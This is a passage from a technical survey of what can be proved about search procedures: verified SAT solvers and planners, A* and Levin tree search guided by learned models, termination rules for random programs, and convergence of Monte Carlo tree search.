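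Dijkstra and Ahrens wrote one such strategy in Rocq and exported it to the programming language OCaml. On small test problems, the solver gave the right answer whenever it finished, and the largest problem it handled had 155 variables and 1,135 clauses. Dijkstra and Ahrens acknowledge that it scales poorly. The termination proof guarantees that the solver will stop but sets no practical limit on how long it takes.

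### Restarts and clauses learned from conflicts

Modern SAT solvers also learn from conflicts by deducing new clauses that help them avoid similar conflicts. This learning involves no training. To save memory, solvers delete some of these clauses. They also sometimes restart, which discards the current values and lets them make different guesses. These techniques make solvers much faster, but they can prevent termination. A solver could learn and delete the same clause forever, or keep restarting before it finishes.

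Blanchette, Fleury and colleagues (2018), in *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget, Restart, and Incrementality*, used Isabelle to prove that suitable rules restore termination. One rule requires the number of steps between restarts to eventually exceed any bound. Since the search can take only a bounded number of steps without a restart, some interval is long enough for it to finish. The intervals need not grow every time, so the solver can use the Luby sequence, which begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and keeps returning to 1 but has no upper limit.

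Another restart rule counts newly learned clauses instead of steps. Only finitely many different clauses exist, and Blanchette and colleagues proved that a solver with a reasonable strategy never learns a clause it already has. If the number of new clauses required between restarts grows without limit, the solver eventually runs out of clauses to learn and must finish. This holds even if it forgets some of its learned clauses at each restart.

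These theorems concern an abstract set of rules. To get a runnable program, Blanchette and colleagues made the rules more detailed in stages and proved that each stage preserved the guarantees they needed. Their fast version does not implement restarts, so the theorems about restarts cover solvers more advanced than the one they produced.

Blanchette and colleagues proved that the main loop in the simpler version of their solver terminates, but only when it starts from a state that meets an invariant. To accept the loop as a terminating program, Isabelle requires a proof that it cannot call itself forever. No such proof exists for arbitrary internal states, because the solver may run forever if it starts from a malformed one. The exported code does not include the restriction to states that meet the invariant, so the caller must ensure that the input is well formed.

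The word "verified" covers guarantees of different strengths. Blanchette and colleagues note that versat, an earlier solver by Oe and colleagues, is not guaranteed to terminate. versat also checks each solution at run time instead of relying on a proof that it will be correct. For a later version of Blanchette and colleagues' own solver, the presentation *IsaSAT* states a theorem that covers only answers other than "unknown". The solver may return "unknown" if its data outgrow the machine's fixed-size integers, a case that the earlier theorem did not have to cover.

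### A planner with a verified translation

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. In a SAT-based planner, an encoder translates the question of whether a plan exists within some length limit into a logical formula, a SAT solver looks for a solution, and a decoder translates the solution back into a plan. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021) used Isabelle to prove that if a plan exists within the limit, any formula the encoder produces has a solution. They also proved that any plan the decoder produces from a solution is valid. The encoder can reject a problem only if it is malformed or uses unsupported features, such as actions with conditional effects.

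The proof does not cover the code that reads the input file and writes the output, which Abdulaziz and Kurz kept short so that people could inspect it. It also does not cover Kissat, the SAT solver in their experiments. The decoder checks any solution Kissat returns against the formula and rejects it if it is false. But if Kissat wrongly reports that no solution exists, neither theorem helps, and the planner will miss a plan that exists. A separate checker, such as the verified one Lammich describes in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, can catch this error if the solver supplies a certificate.

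A SAT-based planner usually raises the length limit until it finds a plan, so it runs forever if none exists. To guarantee termination, it needs an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan, if there is one. It can then stop safely after searching up to that bound. Abdulaziz and others had already verified methods for computing such bounds. Abdulaziz and Kurz describe their translation as the last component needed to build a fully verified planner from those methods and a verified SAT solver.

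Tests against the verified encoder also exposed errors in Madagascar, an established planner. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution although a plan existed within the limit. Such errors are hard to notice in ordinary use because a false report that no plan exists looks the same as a true one.

The verified encoder is about ten times slower than Madagascar and often runs out of memory. In the logistics domain, Kissat found solutions for 358 formulas from the verified encoder and 986 from Madagascar. The verified encoder has about 1,200 lines of code, and its proof has about 17,500.

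Evidence from outside AI also indicates that proofs on this scale prevent errors. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run, and CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Ringer and colleagues report that an automatic testing tool found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

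## Which guarantees survive when a learned model guides the search?

A learned model usually guides a search by scoring the candidates, and the search program examines the best-scoring one next. The rest of the program is unchanged, so a guarantee survives if its proof never relied on the scores being accurate. For the search method A*, the proof that the search stops holds for almost any scores, but the proof that it returns an optimal solution does not. Another method, Levin tree search, has a limit on its running time that holds for any model, although a bad model makes the limit very large.

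### Why A* stops

A* searches for the lowest-cost route from a start state to a goal, where each step between states has a cost. For each state it has reached, it adds g, the cost of the best route found so far, to h, an estimate of the remaining cost given by a function called a heuristic. A* repeatedly removes the state with the lowest total from a waiting list. If that state is a goal, the search stops. Otherwise, A* expands the state, which means generating its neighbours and adding them to the list. If it finds a lower-cost route to a state it has already expanded, it puts that state back on the list.

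A* always stops if each state has finitely many neighbours, every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, a goal is reachable, and the heuristic estimates are finite and never negative.

To see why, take a cheapest route to a goal. Until A* stops, some state on this route is waiting with the lowest possible g, because expanding one state on the route puts the next one on the list. Let M be the largest value of g + h along the route. A* always has a waiting state with a total of at most M, so it never expands a state with a total above M. If M is 20 and every step costs at least 0.1, A* never expands a state reached by a route of more than 200 steps. There are finitely many routes of 200 steps or fewer, and A* expands a state again only after finding a cheaper route to it, so the search must end.

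This proof doesn't need accurate estimates. An untrained network with random weights could supply them, and A* would still stop, though perhaps much later.

The other conditions do matter. If the steps along an endless chain cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the whole chain costs less than 1, and A* may follow it forever while a goal of cost 2 stays on the list. Negative estimates can have the same effect, because an estimate that falls by 1 with every step of cost 1 keeps the sum of path cost and estimate constant. A program can prevent this by replacing negative estimates with zero. If no goal is reachable, A* empties its list and reports failure when there are finitely many states, but it may run forever when there are infinitely many.

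### How one overestimate loses the cheapest route

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. If it also gives zero at every goal, A* returns a cheapest route. When A* takes a goal that it reached at cost C, some state on a cheapest route is still on the list (possibly the goal itself). That state's total is at least C, because A* takes the lowest total. It is also at most the cheapest cost, because the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. C is therefore no more than the cheapest cost.

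Suppose that a step from S to A costs 1, a step from A to the goal G costs 1, and a direct step from S to G costs 3. The true remaining cost at A is 1. After expanding S, A* has A and G on its list:

| Estimate at A | Total for A | Total for G by the direct step | A* takes next | Cost of the returned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | A, then G | 2 |
| 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 | G | 3 |

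With a learned estimate of 5 at A, the search still stops and returns a route to G, so it meets the specification "a route to the goal". It no longer meets "a shortest route to the goal", and nothing in the output shows that a shorter route exists.

### How much more can the answer cost?

The same argument limits the extra cost of the answer. The waiting state's total can exceed the cheapest cost by at most that state's overestimate, so the extra cost is at most the largest overestimate on a cheapest route, as Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) prove in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A**. In the example, the overestimate at A is 4 and the extra cost is 1. If the direct step cost 5.9, A* would still choose it and the extra cost would be 3.9, so the extra cost can come close to the limit.

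The limit can also be a ratio. If the estimate never exceeds w times the true remaining cost, for some w of at least 1, the answer costs at most w times the optimum. Weighted A* deliberately multiplies an admissible estimate by a chosen w. With a w of 1.5, the route it finds may cost up to 50% more than the optimum, but the search is usually faster.

Multiplying an inadmissible estimate by 1.5 gives no such guarantee, because an estimate that was three times too high becomes 4.5 times too high. DeepCubeA, a 2019 system for solving the Rubik's Cube, combines weighted A* with a learned heuristic. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) describes that heuristic as inadmissible, so DeepCubeA's weight does not limit how long its solutions can be.

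A trained network rarely comes with a proven w. The proof would have to cover every state, and the cube has about 4.3 × 10^19. It would also need the true remaining costs, which the search is meant to find, or lower bounds on them. Even a small error near the goal can require a large w. If the network estimates 3 moves for a state that needs 1, w must be at least 3, although the error is only 2 moves.

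One way to limit the solution cost is to combine the network with an existing admissible heuristic. If the program uses the lower of the network's estimate and w times the admissible one, the solution cost is at most w times the optimum, however bad the network is. But a weak admissible heuristic sets a low cap, which discards many of the network's better estimates.

Another way to prove that a heuristic is admissible is to check that it is consistent, meaning that its estimate never falls by more than the cost of the step taken. A consistent heuristic is admissible if it gives zero at the goal. A program can test each step without knowing any true remaining costs, so it can prove consistency if there are few enough steps to test them all.

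However, a heuristic that is consistent on nearly every step may still lead A* to routes much longer than the shortest ones. The percentage of consistency conditions met is therefore not a reliable guide to route quality. *Learning Heuristics for A** (Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković, 2022) trained a network to produce consistent heuristics on random graphs with 16 nodes and tested it on graphs with up to 256. On the largest and most densely connected graphs, the network met 99.5% of the conditions, but the routes A* returned were on average 73.5% longer than the shortest ones. The search on these graphs took about 16 iterations, compared with 130 without a heuristic. On sparse graphs of the same size, the network met 99.8% of the conditions, and the routes were only 0.09% longer than the shortest ones.

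### Training a network not to overestimate

Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to train heuristics that almost never overestimate. They started with pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified version of a puzzle. One such table for the Rubik's Cube covers only the eight corner pieces, which have 88,179,840 arrangements. Any moves that solve the whole cube also solve its corners, so the distances in the table are admissible. The usual way to shrink a table is to group its entries and keep only the lowest in each group, which preserves admissibility but makes the estimates less informative. Futuhi and Sturtevant instead trained small networks to reproduce the tables.

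Their networks give a probability to each possible distance. The standard loss for training such a network, cross-entropy, rewards only the probability on the correct distance, so it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced it with

loss = −log( Σ (k/h*)^β p_k ) − η log p_h*

where h* is the correct distance, p_k is the probability the network gives to distance k, and the sum runs over distances from 1 to h*. If the correct distance is 4 and β is 1, probability on 4 counts in full in the sum, probability on 2 counts half, and probability on 5 or more counts for nothing. The second term, with η much smaller than 1, pulls the network towards the exact distance. This loss penalises overestimates but doesn't rule them out.

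| Pieces in the table | Arrangements | Average estimate, new loss | Average estimate, shrunken table | Overestimates, new loss | Overestimates, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 8.76 | 6.84 | 3 in 10 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 7.45 | 6.83 | 2 in 100,000 | 14 in 1,000 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 6.92 | 6.68 | 9 in 100,000 | 90 in 1,000 |

The shrunken tables never overestimate, and they take up about as much memory as the networks. Admissible estimates are more useful when they are higher, and a search using the corner network generated fewer than half as many states as one using the shrunken corner table. In a fourth test, on the differences between two tables, the new loss left overestimates for 3 arrangements in a million.

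Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner heuristic as fully admissible and put the rate of overestimation below one in a million. Their figures support that rate only for the corners, and even there 3 in 10 million means about 26 overestimated arrangements. The count for the seven edges is about 10,000. Each corner arrangement is shared by about 490 billion positions of the whole cube. An overestimate for the corners is also an overestimate for at least one of these positions, the one reached by starting from a solved cube and reversing a shortest solution for the corners. It need not be an overestimate for all of them, because many need more moves than their corners alone.

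In this case a program can easily close the gap by running the network on all 88 million corner arrangements and storing the right distance for each one it overestimates. The corrected heuristic is admissible, and the exhaustive check is part of the proof. The check has to use the same arithmetic as the search, because Futuhi and Sturtevant trained their networks with 32-bit numbers but ran them with 16-bit ones. No such check is feasible for a network that takes the whole cube as its input. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* proposes training by reinforcement learning, which needs no table of precomputed optimal distances, but tests of the resulting heuristic show only that it was admissible on the states tested.

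### What a bound on the average certifies

Futuhi and Sturtevant also calculate how well a heuristic's performance on training problems predicts its performance on new ones. Suppose that N problems come independently from some source, and that for each we find the largest overestimate on a cheapest route. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected extra cost on a new problem from the same source is at most the average of those N numbers plus an error term. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error term is proportional to

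H √((n + log(1/δ)) / N)

where n is the number of states and H is an upper limit on the overestimates. Four times as many problems roughly halve the error, and an experiment with the corner table showed a decline of this kind.

Like any guarantee from sampling, this one concerns an average over problems from a single source. An expected excess length of 0.01 moves could mean that one problem in a thousand gets a solution 10 moves too long. The bound is also informative only if N is much larger than n, which is impractical for the whole cube. Futuhi and Sturtevant derive related results that replace n with the size of the simplified puzzle, or with quantities that depend mainly on the network's depth and width. These results require fewer problems, but they still concern expected performance.

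### Levin tree search

A* has guarantees about the cost of its answer but no useful limit on how long the search takes. Levin tree search limits the length of the search instead, without guaranteeing anything about the answer's cost. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapting an idea that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The limit applies to every run because the algorithm, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, makes no random choices.

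In Levin tree search, the learned model is a policy that gives a probability to each action available at a node of the search tree. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The search always expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to the probability of the path to it.

Dividing the depth by the probability is essential because a search that always expanded the most probable node could miss a solution forever. Suppose the first action led with probability 1/2 into an infinite chain of nodes with no further choices. Every node in the chain would have probability 1/2, so the search would never reach a solution elsewhere with probability 1/4. In Levin tree search, the ratio of depth to probability rises along the chain, so the search eventually expands the solution.

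Let the solution be at depth d with path probability p, so that its cost is c = d/p. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Along any path, the depth rises and the probability never does, so the cost never falls. Every node that the search expands before the solution therefore has a cost of at most c.
2. Together with the solution, these nodes form a tree. Each node except the root lies on the path to at least one leaf, and a leaf at depth k has k such nodes on its path. The number of nodes is therefore at most 1 plus the sum of the leaves' depths.
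3. A leaf with path probability q has a cost of at most c, so its depth is at most c × q.
4. Each node divides its probability among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1. The sum of their depths is therefore at most c.

The tree has at most 1 + d/p nodes, including the solution, so the search expands at most d/p nodes before it reaches the solution. The proof holds for any policy, trained or not. For a solution 10 steps deep, one bad probability can change the limit dramatically:

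| Probabilities the policy gives to the 10 steps | Path probability | Most expansions before the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every step | 0.107 | About 93 |
| 0.8 for nine steps and 0.001 for one | 0.000134 | About 75,000 |
| 0.8 for nine steps and 0 for one | 0 | No limit |

In the last case, the solution's cost is infinite. If the rest of the tree is endless and contains no other solution, the search never reaches this one.

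Users usually cannot calculate the limit before the run, because d and p depend on a solution the search has not yet found, so anyone who wants a fixed stopping time still has to set a budget. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) gives a version with a budget that returns a solution, "no solution" or "budget reached". It returns "no solution" only after exhausting the tree, so users can tell an abandoned search from a proof that no solution exists.

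### Repairing a policy that rules out the solution

Mixing the learned policy with a uniform one removes the zeros. At each step, the program multiplies the learned probabilities by 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the available actions. With four actions and ε = 0.01, a probability of 0 becomes 0.0025 and a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.7945. The path with one zero then has a limit of about 32,000 expansions. When the policy was already good, the limit rises only slightly, from about 93 to about 100 for the path with 0.8 at every step. If each node has finitely many actions, every solution has a positive probability, so the search is certain to end if any solution exists.

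However, following the learned policy for d steps can multiply the limit by up to 1/(1 − ε)^d. With ε = 0.01, this factor is about 1.1 at depth 10 but more than 20,000 at depth 1,000. Orseau and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing ε as depth increases.

Another method mixes the probabilities of whole paths instead of single steps. With equal weights, its limit is at most twice the better of the two policies' limits. This suits a policy that is either right or wrong throughout. It works poorly when the policy gives zero probability to just one step of the path, because the search must then rely on the uniform policy for the entire path. With four actions and depth 10, the limit is then about 21 million.

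In 2018 experiments, Orseau and colleagues found early evidence that search could compensate for an imperfect policy. They used 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Following a single path sampled from their trained network solved about two thirds of the levels, while Levin tree search with the same network solved all of them. Adding 1% uniform noise cut total expansions from 6.6 million to 5.0 million, making easy levels slightly slower and the hardest ones much faster.

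### Better policies and tighter limits

The limit can also serve as a training target. For a set of solved problems, the sum of d/p is a proven limit on the total number of expansions needed to find those solutions again, and training the policy can lower it. With a neural network, training may settle on poor parameters. Orseau and colleagues instead used context models, which multiply together many small tables of action probabilities, each based on a few features of the current state. This makes the sum a convex function of the parameters, so standard methods can find the best parameters for the given solutions.

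On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the search solved every test problem when guided by context models, but fewer than 1% when guided by a neural network. The theorem covered both policies, but a limit on expansions that exceeds the search budget doesn't guarantee a solution within that budget. On 1,000 scrambled Rubik's Cubes, the search with context models needed an average of 498 expansions and found solutions averaging 81.7 moves, while DeepCubeA needed about 600,000 expansions and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves. DeepCubeA was designed to find short solutions, whereas Orseau and colleagues wanted to find solutions quickly, and their limit on expansions doesn't ensure short solutions.

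*Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) builds on a 2021 method that guides search with both a policy and a heuristic. The method generalises Levin tree search by adding an estimate of the remaining cost when ordering nodes. The paper also describes a common training loop for such models. The search runs on a set of problems with a limit on expansions, the models learn from the solutions, and the limit rises when a full pass solves no new problems.

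Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) improved the limit itself in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*. The sum of the leaves' depths counts a node once for every leaf below it. Their new limit avoids this repetition by adding up 1/p for every node on the path, including the root. For 10 steps with probability 0.8 each, the limit on the number of nodes falls from 94 to 42. If one of those steps instead has probability 0.001, the limit falls from about 75,000 to between 7,500 and 33,000, depending on where that step comes.

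The same work introduces rerooting, which in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every node and divides the effort among these searches according to weights. Suppose a solution lies 100 levels down in a tree with two actions per node, with a recognisable landmark halfway. An uninformed search may visit about 2^100 nodes. A search that restarts at the landmark visits about 2^50 nodes to reach it and another 2^50 to reach the solution. In general, if the original search takes T steps, rerooting at q well-placed points can reduce this to the order of q times the q-th root of T. Misleading landmarks use up some of the effort, so the improvement depends on the quality of the weights as well as the policy. Orseau and colleagues left open how to learn the weights, and *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) continues the work on rerooting.

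### A language model as the policy

A language model already assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it can act as the policy. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search with a language model as the policy. Each node of the tree is a partial answer, and each step adds a "thought", such as one move in a puzzle or one line of reasoning. Listing every possible thought would take too long, so the program samples at most three at each node and removes duplicates.

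The original limit applies to every solution in the full tree, but the program may never sample the thoughts that lead to a particular solution. Pendurkar and Sharon therefore prove a limit for the sampled tree only. The search reaches a finished answer after at most d/p expansions, where d/p is the lowest value for any finished answer in that tree. It generates at most three times that many thoughts.

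The search returns the first answer that the model finishes, whether or not it is correct, so the theorem limits the amount of work, while correctness depends on the model. In the experiments, a separate program scored the answers afterwards. The best result was on logical reasoning problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, where Levin tree search was right 70.4% of the time and depth-first search was right 49.0% of the time. With the same model on block-stacking problems that needed 12 steps, Levin tree search scored 6.5% and depth-first search scored 0%. These are small models from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the search methods than about what current language models can do.

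The limit can also be too large to matter. If each thought has 20 tokens (the pieces of text that the model generates) and each token has probability 0.9, a path of 10 thoughts has a probability of about 7 × 10^-10, which makes the limit about 14 billion expansions. But a tree with at most three branches per node and a depth of 10, the maximum in two of the three types of problem tested, has at most 88,573 nodes. The caps on branching and depth therefore guarantee termination within far fewer expansions than the theorem does, and their guarantee holds for any policy.

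Pendurkar and Sharon also add about 10^-14 to each path probability to avoid dividing by zero. This gives an impossible path a finite cost, but unlike mixing with a uniform policy, it doesn't restore the limit. The proof requires the leaves' probabilities to add up to at most 1, and adding a constant to each one pushes the sum above 1 when there are enough leaves. Neither repair can recover a solution that the program never sampled. A second run may sample a different tree, so whether the tree contains a correct answer depends partly on chance.

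## What can be proved about a procedure that makes random choices?

A procedure that makes random choices can behave differently each time it runs on the same input, so proofs about it usually concern probabilities. We can sometimes prove that it stops with probability one, and sometimes also that its average running time is finite. For Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning, most theorems describe what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, and give much less information about a run stopped after finitely many steps.

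### One random walk with three outcomes

Consider a program that holds a whole number, starting at 10. At each step it lowers the number by 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise raises it by 1. It stops when the number reaches zero. An endless run is always possible, because the program could keep stepping up, but its likelihood depends on the chance of stepping down:

| Chance of stepping down | Chance of ever stopping | Expected number of steps |
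|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Infinite |
| 0.4 | About 0.017 | Infinite |

With 0.75 or 0.5, the program has almost-sure termination. Only with 0.75 does it also stop in finite expected time.

Let p be the chance of stepping down and h the chance that the number ever falls one below its current value. The program either steps down at once, or steps up and must then come down two levels, which it does with probability h². So h = p + (1 − p)h². The solutions are 1 and p/(1 − p), and h is the smaller. For p = 0.4, h is 2/3, so the chance of coming down all ten levels and stopping is (2/3)^10, or about 0.017. For p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, h is 1, so the chance of stopping is also 1.

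The same reasoning gives the expected times. If t is the expected number of steps needed to come down one level, then t = 1 + (1 − p) × 2t. With p = 0.75, t is 2, so coming down ten levels takes 20 steps on average. With p = 0.5, the equation becomes t = 1 + t, which no finite number satisfies, so the expected time is infinite.

Most runs can be short even when the average length is infinite. With p = 0.5, about half of all runs stop within 220 steps, but about 8% are still going after 10,000 steps and about 0.8% after a million. These rare long runs make the average infinite. With p = 0.75, fewer than 1 run in 10,000 lasts longer than 100 steps.

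Knowing the expected running time helps in setting a budget. If the expected time is 20 steps, at most 10% of runs can reach 200 steps, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above 20. Almost-sure termination alone gives no such limit. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee and Fu, 2015) also looks for stronger limits, where the chance of exceeding a budget falls exponentially as the budget grows.

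### The ranking-supermartingale rule

An ordinary ranking function must fall at every step. The number in the walk cannot serve as one, because even with p = 0.75 it rises a quarter of the time. For programs that make random choices, the usual substitute only has to fall on average.

*Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) describes a supermartingale as a random quantity whose expected next value, given its history, is never more than its current value. A ranking supermartingale is also non-negative, and its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the program stops. A program with a ranking supermartingale that starts at V stops with probability one and takes at most V/ε steps on average. *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states the rule in this form.

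The proof is that each step lowers the quantity by at least ε on average, so the total expected fall is at least ε times the expected number of steps. The quantity starts at V and never becomes negative, so the total expected fall cannot exceed V.

For the walk with p = 0.75, the quantity is the number itself. It falls by 1 with probability 0.75 and rises by 1 with probability 0.25, so it falls by 0.5 per step on average. It starts at 10, so the expected number of steps is at most 10/0.5 = 20, which is also the true value.

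The fixed minimum ε is essential. Take the walk with p = 0.4 and assign the value 0.9^x to each positive number x, and zero to the stopping state. The expected value falls by roughly 1.6% or more at every step, yet the program probably never stops. As x grows, 0.9^x approaches zero, and so does the expected decrease, so no fixed ε works.

### Proving that the fair walk stops

With p = 0.5, the number in the walk doesn't change on average, so it isn't a ranking supermartingale. No other quantity can be one either, because the rule would then prove that the expected time is finite, and the expected time is infinite.

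McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, give a rule that does cover the fair walk. It requires a non-negative quantity V with three properties:

1. V is positive for as long as the program keeps running.
2. The expected value of V never rises.
3. At each step, V falls by at least d(V) with probability at least p(V). Both functions are always positive, and neither increases as V increases.

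For the fair walk, V is the number itself, d is always 1 and p is always 1/2. The number stays the same on average, which the rule allows, and half the time it falls by 1. The walk therefore stops with probability one.

To see why the rule works, suppose we set a ceiling H for the walk. From any number up to H, at most H downward steps in a row would end the run. The chance of this is always at least 1/2^H, so with probability 1 the walk eventually reaches zero or rises above H. If it rises above H with probability e, those runs alone contribute at least e × H to the expected value of the number. That expected value never exceeds 10, so e is at most 10/H, which is 1% for a ceiling of 1,000 and 0.001% for a ceiling of a million. Since H can be as large as we like, the chance of never reaching zero is zero.

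The condition on d rules out the misleading quantity 0.9^x, because the guaranteed fall in this quantity shrinks as the quantity itself shrinks. For large x, it falls only when the walk steps up, and each such step lowers it by a tenth of its current value.

Almost-sure termination can be combined with an invariant, just as ordinary termination can. If every possible outcome of each random choice preserves the invariant, any answer the program returns is correct, and the program returns an answer with probability 1. The rule gives no information about how long the program takes.

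### Do such proofs always exist?

McIver and colleagues knew from older mathematics that their rule must also cover a fair walk on a two-dimensional grid, but they could not find a formula for V. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, gave an explicit proof. Their rule uses two quantities where the earlier rule used only V. One never rises on average and shows that the program is unlikely to wander off forever, and the other measures the distance to a stopping state.

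They also proved that the new rule is relatively complete. Whenever a program stops with probability one, suitable quantities exist, and formulas of ordinary arithmetic can express them. The completeness is relative because the user must still be able to prove the arithmetic statements the rule produces. The earlier rule is relatively complete too, although McIver and colleagues had believed it wasn't. These results cover random choices among finitely many options, such as coin tosses and dice. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana leave open whether a similar result holds for numbers drawn from a continuous distribution. Completeness doesn't provide a method for finding the quantities, but some tools search for them automatically, and a trained network can propose them for a checker to confirm.

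Related rules bound the chance of stopping when it is less than one. For the walk with p = 0.4, the quantity (2/3)^x stays the same on average and equals 1 when the program stops. It starts at (2/3)^10, so the chance of stopping is at most about 0.017. Proofs of lower bounds need more care. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana found a counterexample to an earlier published rule and corrected the rule.

### How hard is it to decide whether a random program stops?

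For ordinary programs, deciding termination on every input is harder than deciding it on one. *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) proves that deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates almost surely on a single input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program terminates on every input.

Their argument turns any ordinary program Q into a random program:

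1. The program tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and counts the tails.
2. If there were i tails, it runs Q on input number i, counting from zero.

Every input has some chance of being chosen. If Q stops on all of them, the random program stops with probability one. If Q runs forever on input 3, the random program runs forever with probability at least 1/16. A method that decided almost-sure termination could therefore decide whether Q stops on every input.

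Finite expected time needs a different construction. Here the random program simulates Q on each input in turn, one step per pass, and tosses a coin after each pass to decide whether to stop. Whenever Q finishes an input, the program runs 2^x extra steps, where x is the number of passes so far. The chance of getting that far is 1/2^x, so each finished input adds 1 to the expected running time. The expected time is therefore infinite if Q finishes every input, because these additions never end, and finite if Q runs forever on some input, because there are then only finitely many additions.

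This makes finite expected time on one input about as hard to decide as almost-sure termination. Finite expected time on every input is harder.

It becomes harder again if the program also contains nondeterministic choices, which are made by something outside the program's control, such as a user. A proof must cover every way of making them. To make a proof hold for any learned model, one can treat the model's outputs as nondeterministic choices. Dijkstra and Ahrens give an example without randomness, proving that their SAT solver stops whichever variables it guesses.

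Suppose an outside player may gamble as often as they like before the program does its main work. Each gamble ends the program with probability 1/2 and otherwise quadruples the remaining work. After n gambles, the program is still running with probability 1/2^n and has 4^n units of work left, so the expected work is 2^n. If the player gambles forever, the program ends after two gambles on average. The expected time is therefore finite whatever the player decides, but no single upper bound holds for every decision. The program has no ranking supermartingale, because one would give such a bound.

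Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, use a more elaborate game of this kind and prove how hard the general problem is. Almost-sure termination can be written as a statement about numbers: for every margin of error, there is a number of steps after which the chance of still running is within that margin. Once nondeterministic choices are allowed, no statement about numbers alone can express finite expected time, which needs a statement about all possible infinite sequences of choices. Almost-sure termination does not become harder in this way.

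### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

Monte Carlo tree search evaluates actions by simulating what might follow them. In each simulation, the program starts at the current state, chooses actions down to some depth and estimates the value of the state it reaches. It then updates the average result of every action it chose. If the number of simulations and their depth are fixed, the search must stop, but it is harder to prove how good its answer is.

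To choose an action, the search must balance those that have done well against those it has rarely tried. The standard version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), chooses the action with the highest score:

score = average result so far + C √(log t / s)

where t is the number of visits to the current state, s is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. Suppose that C is 1 and that, after 100 visits, the search has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.4. The bonuses are about 0.23 and 0.68, so the search tries the weaker action next.

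### The gap in the convergence proof

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in 2006 and argued that its estimates converge to the true values. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain why the proof is incomplete.

A logarithmic bonus suits independent samples from a fixed source, because the chance of a given error in their average falls exponentially with the size of the error. Results at the bottom of the tree may be samples of this kind. Higher up, each result depends on choices made below, and those choices change as the search learns, so the results are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed source. The 2006 proof nevertheless used a lemma that needs a form of independence.

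The proof probably cannot be repaired as it stands. Audibert and colleagues showed in 2009 that the claimed exponential behaviour fails even for a single choice among actions with independent rewards. If the best action does badly in its first few trials, the algorithm may neglect it for a long time because the bonus grows slowly. Such runs are rare, but not exponentially rare. The original argument therefore doesn't prove that UCT with a logarithmic bonus converges, although it might still converge.

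Shah and colleagues replaced the bonus with one proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2). After a million visits, √(log t) is about 3.7 and t^(1/4) is about 32, so the new rule returns to neglected actions much more often. They assume finitely many actions, bounded rewards and actions whose next state is certain. The analysis also assumes that each choice has a single best action. Under these conditions, after n simulations to depth H, the expected estimate differs from the true value by at most

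γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and ε₀ is the largest error in the estimates at the bottom of the tree.

More simulations shrink only the second term. If γ is 0.9, the depth is 10 and the estimates at the bottom of the tree can be wrong by up to 1, the first term stays at about 0.35. When a trained network supplies those estimates, its errors limit the accuracy the theorem can guarantee.

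Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used a bonus proportional to t^(1/2)/s, which is also polynomial and which they regard as qualitatively similar to theirs. However, their theorem doesn't cover this formula because it requires a bonus that shrinks no faster than s^(−1/2).

In many tasks, the same action can lead to different states. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues extended the analysis to such tasks in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025), provided that the probability of each outcome is fixed. They split each step into a choice by the search and a random outcome. Over many trials, the frequency of each outcome approaches its probability, so the average result of each action still converges in the way the earlier proof requires. Cömer and colleagues suggest poker as an application, but the theorem wouldn't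 apply directly to an opponent who adapts, because the probabilities would change.

### What does a limit theorem tell someone with 10,000 simulations?

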